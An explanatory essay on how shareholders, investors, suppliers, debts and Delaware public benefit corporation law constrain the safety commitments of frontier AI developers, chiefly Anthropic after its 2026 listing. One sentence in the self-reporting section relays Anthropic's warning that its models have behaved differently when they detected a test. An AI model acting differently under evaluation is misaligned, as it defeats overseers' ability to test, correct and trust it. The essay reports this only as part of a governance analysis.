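# Safety commitments and shareholder interests at frontier AI companies

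## What it means to be a safety lab with shareholders

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both say they exist to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity, and both sell shares to investors who expect a return. They have also made safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety or ethics. Some of these promises cost money to keep, because the company may have to hold back a product, turn away a customer, or run tests on computing power that could have earned revenue. Whether the company keeps them depends a good deal on who owns it, who sits on its board, and what the law requires of those people.

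### Shares, boards and duties

Equity is ownership of a company in the form of shares. A share may carry a claim on profits, a vote, or both. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting stock, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Shareholders earn a return when the company pays out part of its profit as a dividend, or when the share price rises and they sell. Young companies that reinvest their income in growth rarely pay dividends, so their investors mostly depend on the share price rising.

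Shareholders usually elect a company's board of directors rather than run the company themselves. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so control depends mostly on who fills its seats. Anthropic and OpenAI are exceptions to the usual arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

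Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care roughly means informing oneself before deciding, and loyalty means not using the position for private gain. Neither requires directors to maximize profit this quarter, and American courts give them wide room to judge what serves the company in the long run. Directors of an ordinary corporation can therefore vote for an expensive safety test if they can connect it to shareholders' interests, for example because it prevents a scandal or reassures customers. Without such a connection, the decision is harder to justify under their duty to shareholders.

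Oreskovic gives Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to the end of September 2026 as $33.2 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month. In a hypothetical case, the company holds back a new model for three months because a test turned up something alarming, and the delay reduces its sales over those months by a tenth, or about $1.1 billion. How could a director justify that loss to shareholders if the danger would have fallen on strangers, and not on the company or its customers?

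A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. When safety conflicts with returns, directors may lawfully choose safety, but PBC status does not require them to.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic has reworded its public benefit once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who read its incorporation papers, found that the earliest document, from 2021, commits the company to developing AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later ones say "the long term benefit of humanity". Both wordings are broad enough to cover many decisions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors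 to discount Anthropic's stock.

### How the hybrid arose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't sell shares and must rely on donations, loans and its own earnings. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to help it scale up its research and products, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The subsidiary could take investors' money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned it into a public benefit corporation (PBC). When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest.

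Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start. Former OpenAI leaders founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Its first investors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who both also donated to AI safety work. That first round raised $124 million, a small sum for a frontier AI company today.

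### The argument for building what one fears

Why would people who think a technology could be catastrophic set out to build it? The case that Anthropic's founders make has four steps.

1. Advanced AI is coming anyway. Several rich companies and more than one country are working on it, and they would carry on if one group of worried researchers abstained.
2. Influence requires being at the frontier. Researchers need the most capable models in order to study what is dangerous about them, and rivals and governments pay more attention to a company that builds such models than to one that only comments on them.
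3. The frontier requires capital, chiefly for the computing power that trains and runs the models.
4. Capital requires shares. Donors do not give on this scale, and investors who take so large a risk want a part of the gains.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion, more money than any charity has. OpenAI's leaders also cite the need for capital. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called a stock market listing the "most likely path" given how much capital the company needs, and quoted its finance chief, Sarah Friar, on how much bigger public markets are than private ones.

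The claim that advanced AI is "coming anyway" is much harder to settle, because a company that joins a race also speeds it up. Critics who share the founders' worries about AI say the founders sped up the race twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a rival that gave everyone else a reason to hurry. Defenders reply that if everyone who fears the technology refuses to work on it, the frontier will be left to the people who fear it least, and the world may gain only a little time. The disagreement depends on how much later advanced AI would have arrived without Anthropic and how much good the extra time would have done, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

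The argument for selling shares also has no obvious stopping point. If each generation of models costs more than the last, the reasoning that justified the first sale also justifies the next, and every sale brings in more people with a claim on the company.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders want influence over how frontier AI develops, and they also claim that a safety-minded company at the frontier leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In theory, when one company adopts a practice that its competitors lack, job candidates, customers and officials begin to ask the competitors why they haven't done the same, and the competitors copy it. The pioneer loses whatever advantage it had, which on this view is a success, and looks for the next practice. Amodei's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model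 as it computes. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had no commercial use, and other companies then built their own teams.

Proponents can also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which links the capabilities of its models to required safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a comparable framework within about eight months. The order of events fits the claim but is weak evidence of cause. The British government was asking all the leading developers for published safety policies that same autumn, so some convergence would probably have happened even if no company had gone first.

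The mechanism also looks better suited to practices that require small commercial sacrifices than to those that require large ones. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow development alone because it believes a slowdown would not help unless the whole industry joined. This position is consistent with the view that influence requires being at the frontier, but it means the company does not offer to lead by example on the measure that would require the largest sacrifice.

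### Who has which legal form

Not every frontier developer has an unusual structure. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratories all sit inside conventional corporations.

| Developer | Legal form | Can the public buy shares? (early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Yes, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Not yet |
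| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent, a conventional corporation | Yes, through Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a conventional corporation | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Meta | Conventional corporation | Yes |

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started out as a benefit corporation as well and gave up that status the following year, well before it became part of SpaceX. So the form is not permanent.

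Oreskovic calls Anthropic the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public, meaning that it has no other large business. Alphabet and Meta shareholders are mostly invested in search or social media, and SpaceX also launches rockets. A costly decision about an AI model has a modest effect on the accounts of companies like those. Anthropic's shareholders have more reason to mind such a decision because the company has no other large source of revenue to offset the cost.

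### The size of the stakes

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. The company sold about 956 million of the shares for $79.4 billion, and existing holders sold the rest for just under $2 billion. The banks managing the sale had an option on another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion. Including the option and the $26 billion of non-voting stock, the total is $119.5 billion, the figure Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026).

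The price put the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic. SpaceX went public in June at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion, but raised less, $75 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the 980 million in the main offering were only about one in twenty. A fair number of the buyers were ordinary savers, for whom the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

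Anthropic's shares rallied on their first day of trading, fell by more than 10 percent on the second, and slipped below the issue price on 24 November, as CP24 reported in *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). By Friday 4 December they had recovered to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). A few weeks of trading during a wider fall in AI stocks is very weak evidence of what investors think of Anthropic's promises.

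On 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, OpenAI said that it had filed confidentially for a listing, which lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it. ABC News put the company's value at $852 billion at the time. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments, and that he was happy to do it "as a private company". In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

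Altman's explanation illustrates a recurring difficulty in this subject, which is that outsiders can be unable to tell a sincere decision from a convenient one. He was speaking days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the industry's recklessness, and safety may well have been the reason for the delay. But OpenAI had already said in June that a listing "may be a while" because some things it wanted to do were likely easier as a private company, and it gave no safety reason then. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the fears valid but wondered whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic futures than about present concerns while investors wait for a way to get more than $180 billion of their money out.

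Critics of the double role make three main complaints. The first is that ethical commitments serve as competitive positioning, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and win regulators' goodwill. The second is that a private company that decides for itself what its AI may do takes a power that belongs to the public, however good its intentions. The third, which the listing has made the most pressing, is that promises to society conflict with shareholders' interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that the new pressure for profits would test Anthropic's founding commitment.

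## How investors, suppliers and debts press on a company's decisions

Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but neither can vote in ordinary shareholder ballots. They can still affect what the company does because it rents much of its computing power from them, sells its models through their cloud services, and has agreements with both for more funding.

A company that trains frontier models will usually need more money and more chips next year than it has now. Whoever can supply them may refuse, raise the price or attach conditions. Executives know this, so they may drop a plan that would upset a supplier before anyone objects. Because nobody has to make a threat, outsiders rarely find proof for or against this kind of influence.

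### Owners without votes

Anthropic's final prospectus lists stakes of 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the issue price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, and the two companies had invested roughly $51 billion. Both hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote. These shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

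Amazon can't vote out a director who delayed a model. It could sell its shares, and a large sale would lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares. But Amazon has $161 billion at stake, so it would lose money too.

The contracts also limit how much each can own. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, gives the caps as 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google, and each investor can waive its own. Money above the cap stays in interest-free notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. If Amazon converted all its notes it would own 23.6 percent, according to Lichtenberg, but it chose not to waive the cap for the listing. (Its 14.6 percent already looks like too much. The likely explanation is that the cap applies to a larger count of shares, including some not yet issued. Of the roughly 18 billion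 shares that Anthropic's valuation implies, Amazon holds about 11 percent.)

Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, where they keep a fee and can see what Anthropic charges. They could also give their own models priority for scarce computing capacity. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, thinks they involve the deep conflicts of interest that regulators had worried about.

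These interests don't clearly push for or against safety. If Anthropic held back a new Claude model for six months, Google would lose as a shareholder but might gain as the maker of Gemini, a rival model family. Google's cloud business would collect minimum payments either way. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much capacity it uses.

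### The next round

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public. A company that raises money repeatedly has to stay attractive to potential investors as well as existing ones.

Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar in a message to staff, parts of which *WIRED* published in July 2025. A year earlier, the company had ruled out Saudi buyers for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling, citing national security, and Amodei had often argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. He told staff that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He conceded that the deal would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person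 should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Critics saw hypocrisy, as Amodei had predicted. A more serious objection is that the argument has no natural limit. If rivals' willingness to take the money justifies taking it, their willingness to do almost anything else that helps them compete might justify doing that too.

In his defense, Amodei argued that a company can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, decline to follow it alone. Anthropic had opposed building large data centers in the Gulf because whoever hosts the machines may gain some control over them. A purely financial stake gives an investor no such control. But he saw a danger that the unspoken promise of money in future rounds would give the investors soft power and make later requests harder to refuse. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could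 raise without agreeing to anything else, and then refuse any further demands.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead its $30 billion round in February 2026. Nobody has shown that either investor asked Anthropic to change its conduct. The chief executive's message is still unusually good evidence that investors can gain influence without control, because he was explaining privately to his own staff how this can happen.

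### Money that arrives on conditions

Some investors make further funding depend on a company's performance. Under an agreement from March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more through December 2030. The additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses the targets. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. The public can't check how demanding these conditions are, because Anthropicblacked out both the revenue targets and the capacity milestones, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

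If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons and its revenue falls below a target, Google may postpone a payment when Anthropic's income has already weakened. This can happen even if nobody at Google has an opinion about the safety decision.

For now, these conditions matter less than they could. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic reports having historically exceeded the targets, and that Google used up half of what it had offered by buying another $10 billion of shares at the listing. About $25 billion of conditional money from the two companies remains, compared with about $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sales. Zinner also cautions that a supplier having contractual rights does not show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic.

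OpenAI offers a clearer case of investors tying funding to a company's structure. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. Public officials also had a large say in the restructuring. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control altogether, but it gave up that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring in October.

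Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, held a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion at the time. Fortune reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most kinds of work. Earlier terms had excluded AGI from Microsoft's license and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it. The October deal assigned verification to an independent panel. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

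Newer investors have since diluted Microsoft's share of OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon paid $15 billion up front and made the other $35 billion conditional. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, and Amazon rents it computing power, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has owners that are also its suppliers. Amazon has now invested in both.

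### Chips on credit

Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has a still closer financial tie to Anthropic. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, the loan of up to $42 billion could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of computing capacity. Anthropic can use the loan only to pay rent to Broadcom. The interest rate is 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. At the lower rate, $1 billion borrowed for rent would grow to a debt of about $1.56 billion in five years.

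Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing in which a newly formed company buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults in certain ways, a large part of the lease could fall due at once, and Anthropic might be unable to use the loan to pay it. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing.

The directors' freedom to put safety ahead of shareholders' returns does not release the company from its debts. Once Anthropic has signed a lease, it owes the rent whether or not it thinks its next model is safe enough to sell.

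### The arithmetic of delay

In late October, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion of cash and $16.8 billion of third-quarter revenue, alongside the roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. At that rate, revenue would be $67.2 billion a year, so the commitments equaled about 12 years of revenue. The cash would have covered about a sixth of them.

Later filings raised the figures for both Anthropic's compute commitments and its revenue. The commitments now total $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), and third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). At that quarterly rate, the commitments equal a little over 13 years of revenue.

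The ratio overstates the burden, because the payments run until 2045 and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier. Some of the commitments may also never come due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion that depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or that one side can still cancel. The near-term payments are a better guide to the pressure on Anthropic. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic must also pay its staff.

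Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments than the company has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The company tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

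The cost of one quarter without growth depends on how fast the company would otherwise have grown. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. The assumption here is that it would keep rising by that amount every quarter, but that a delayed model would keep it flat for one quarter, after which growth would resume at the same pace.

| Quarter | Revenue without a delay ($ billion) | Revenue after one flat quarter ($ billion) |
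|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 22.4 | 17.0 |
| Q1 2027 | 27.8 | 22.4 |
| Q2 2027 | 33.2 | 27.8 |
| Q3 2027 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Year | 121.8 | 100.2 |

The delay costs $5.4 billion in the first quarter and $21.6 billion over the year, because revenue stays behind by the same amount each quarter. If revenue would have kept growing by 47 percent a quarter without the delay, as it did in the third quarter, the year's loss is about $62 billion. That is probably too high, since growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter. Both figures leave out customers who move to a rival during the delay and don't return.

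Most of the lost revenue would also be lost cash, because much of Anthropic's computing bill stays the same when usage falls. The main exception is its capacity from SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could use idle machines for safety testing, but that wouldn't help pay for them.

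### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind depended on Google for everything after Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. In the sale, DeepMind's founders obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had then spent years seeking a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

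The founders had little to bargain with when seeking independence, because DeepMind couldn't fund itself. Google owned all the shares and covered the losses, and DeepMind's revenue came mostly from work for other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year.

Anthropic's founders set up the company's unusual controls before they raised the largest sums, and the company buys from several competing suppliers. If Amazon became difficult to deal with, Google would probably take the business. Depending on one rich owner also has advantages. DeepMind never had to satisfy outside investors, and it spent years on research with no obvious market, including predicting protein structures.

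### What reserves can buy

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it now has too much money for anyone to pressure it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Adding the $117 billion from the share sales gives about $264 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since. That is more than three and a half times the commitments due in the first twelve months, and the $21.6 billion delay in the table would use up about 8 percent of it.

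Anthropic is roughly breaking even. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its adjusted margin was 15 percent, though that measure excludes stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations. Amodei has said he plans computing purchases around a scenario near the tenth percentile of expected growth, so that the company can still pay if demand falls short.

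On these numbers, Anthropic can afford to hold back a model for a quarter, so its leaders couldn't credibly blame a lack of money if they released a dangerous one. Its largest outside owners also can't punish the directors for a delay, because their shares are non-voting.

If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company's reserves would run out at about the end of 2030, with nearly half of its total commitments still to pay. Commitments due before then come to $451.6 billion. Other operating costs, if they also stayed level and excluding the donation charges, would add roughly $96 billion. Revenue would bring in about $288 billion over the same period, leaving a shortfall of about $260 billion to be met from reserves.

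Four years is a long time in this industry, and longer than one might expect from the argument about investor pressure. But the figure assumes flat revenue, which is optimistic for a company that has stopped releasing better models while its rivals keep releasing them, because its customers could leave long before the money ran out.

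## What a public benefit corporation must do, and who can enforce it

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies register. Delaware created this type of corporation in 2013, and the rules for it fill only a few pages.

### Three interests without weights

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost anything qualifies, because the statute defines a public benefit as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Its examples include art, medicine, religion and technology.

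Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' returns, the chosen benefit, and the interests of those the company materially affects. It does not weight or rank them, and the board has to decide who is materially affected. For a frontier AI developer, that could mean its users, the workers whose jobs its models take over, or, if the founders are right about the dangers, everybody.

In the hypothetical three-month delay that costs Anthropic $1.1 billion in sales, suppose the directors think that releasing the model at once carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $500 million, less than the lost sales. If they put the chance at one in a hundred, the expected damage is $5 billion, more than four times the lost sales. Delaware law doesn't specify which probability they should use, or even require them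 to make this calculation, so a board can balance the three interests and still decide either to release the model or to delay it.

### How far the law protects directors

Directors who take the balancing seriously face little legal risk. Under section 365(b), they satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Roughly, they must read the test results, have no personal conflict of interest, and avoid an absurd decision. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict under the balancing rule.

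Courts had said almost nothing about these duties until July 2026, when Delaware's Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarizes the facts. MPower Financing, a student lender and a PBC, was short of cash in early 2025 and at risk of breaching its debt terms. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted a rescue from two existing lenders, whose stake could rise from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued.

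In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. This is the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company. In the Delaware Court of Chancery, Nathan Cook held that the rule doesn't bind the directors of a PBC, because they can't both pursue the highest price above all else and balance it against other interests. He dismissed the suit under section 365(b). *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, explains that the court took the "sound judgment" condition to exclude only corporate waste, which is roughly a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would make it.

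The decision is a good sign for PBC directors, but it comes from one trial judge, and the shareholders argued a narrow case. They conceded that the committee was independent and complained only that it had not searched properly for a better offer, not that it had weighed the three interests badly. Cook also left open whether stricter review might apply to another PBC sale.

This protection covers directors who delay a model at great expense and directors who release one after reading an alarming test result and discussing it properly, as long as they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. Even if a shareholder won, they would often collect nothing from the directors personally. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, so a company can exempt its directors from paying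 damages for it. A court could still block a decision or order the board to reconsider it.

### Who can sue, and what listing changed

The people with the most at stake in a dangerous release can't sue over the balance at all. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. If someone used a Claude model to attack a hospital, the patients might sue Anthropic over their injuries. But they couldn't ask a court to decide whether the board had given their interests enough weight. (OpenAI has an additional overseer, because state attorneys general supervise the nonprofit that controls it.)

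Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

| Company | Smallest holding that allows a suit | Value of that holding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at $83 a share, if it were still private | 2 percent, or about 361 million shares | $30 billion |
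| Anthropic at $83 a share, as a listed company | About 24,100 shares | $2 million |
| OpenAI at its June 2026 valuation of $852 billion | 2 percent | $17 billion |

Listing on Nasdaq cut the minimum holding needed to bring such a case by a factor of 15,000. Before the listing, probably only Amazon, Google and a few other large holders could have brought one. Now a modest pension fund can, as can a thousand savers together if each holds 25 shares, worth a little over $2,000. Section 367 covers outstanding shares in general, so non-voting shares appear to count as well.

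This is still a higher bar than shareholders of a traditional corporation face. Delaware sets no minimum holding for them to sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials. Someone with a single share of Alphabet could try to bring such a suit against its directors, though it would need a different legal basis.

A hedge fund might use the new right to sue because the board delayed a profitable model. An AI safety group could also buy $2 million of stock and sue because the board released a dangerous model, provided it owned the shares when the board made the decision. Both would then have to get past section 365(b), which is much harder than raising $2 million, so listing has made these cases far easier to start but not noticeably easier to win.

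### A report the company writes about itself

To challenge how the board balanced competing interests, a shareholder needs to know what the board did. Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the objectives the board set for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives.

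The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the results. It does not need an outside auditor. A company can commit in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement, or obtain third-party certification, but the law requires none of these. Even without a commitment to publish, the statement would be unlikely to stay private at a company with as many shareholders as Anthropic now has.

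The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News of a Silicon Valley bubble where people really do think their work is for the good of humanity. Directors who believe this could sincerely choose as their standard the number of hospitals using their model, report truthfully that it had doubled, and leave out how many dangerous capabilities the model had acquired.

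Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, thinks Anthropic has written rules for itself and explained particular decisions well, but remains vulnerable in how it monitors its own failures. Gadinis points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. AI makes failures harder to catch because even insiders may not know about them. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring misses some deployments, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

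Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing describes the risks to investors in detail but covers little of the risk to everyone else, and that AI companies should have to produce a second kind of prospectus about that risk. The closest document Delaware law requires is the statement that public benefit corporations must make every two years, which goes only to shareholders.

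### Why investors and critics both object

Shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it gives the board more power at their expense, according to ABC News. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. The founders' opening letter in the prospectus describes how the company once held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Investors can reasonably take this as notice that the company may do so again.

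Investors also have some reason to be wary of people who put a mission above profit. Fortune (2026) covered a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. By the magazine's count, only three for-profit ventures have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed spectacularly, another had a meltdown, and the third is Anthropic. Three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

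Other critics think investors have too little to fear. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the best-known version of this argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). The two law professors argue that directors depend on shareholders for their seats and often receive much of their pay in shares. Even if the law lets directors weigh the interests of other stakeholders, such as employees, customers, neighbors and others whom the company affects, they will still tend to favor shareholders when those interests really conflict. The professors argue that this discretion also gives directors an excuse for doing badly for shareholders. They can say they were looking after society, and nobody can disprove it because the balance between these interests can't be measured.

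Bebchuk and Tallarita draw some of their evidence from the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. In 2019, 181 of its members signed a statement announcing that they would serve all stakeholders. The researchers asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had approved it. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so the executives probably did not think they were making one.

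A later study with Kobi Kastiel, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), used better evidence from more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders. The directors negotiated high prices for shareholders and often good terms for executives, but obtained almost nothing for employees or anyone else. Those laws only permit directors to look beyond shareholders. Delaware requires PBC directors to do so, but the requirement is not much stronger than a permission because none of its beneficiaries can enforce it.

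The argument fits Anthropic less well in one respect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the shareholders, elects most of Anthropic's directors, which weakens one of the main incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe. This difference comes from the trust rather than from PBC status, so the incentive would remain at an ordinary PBC, where shareholders elect the board.

### The Twitter sale and the drift toward profit

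The best reply to the critics is that a PBC's directors have more freedom to refuse a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 for about $44 billion. Gadinis thinks Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing the offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, because it was so far above what their advisers considered the company to be worth. Directors of a PBC could have refused it. *Drakes Landing* has since made this reading more secure.

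Gadinis's example depends on the condition about price, because Delaware courts have let ordinary boards turn down generous offers when the directors believed the company would be worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors would have had trouble using that justification if their only reason for refusing was concern about the public forum.

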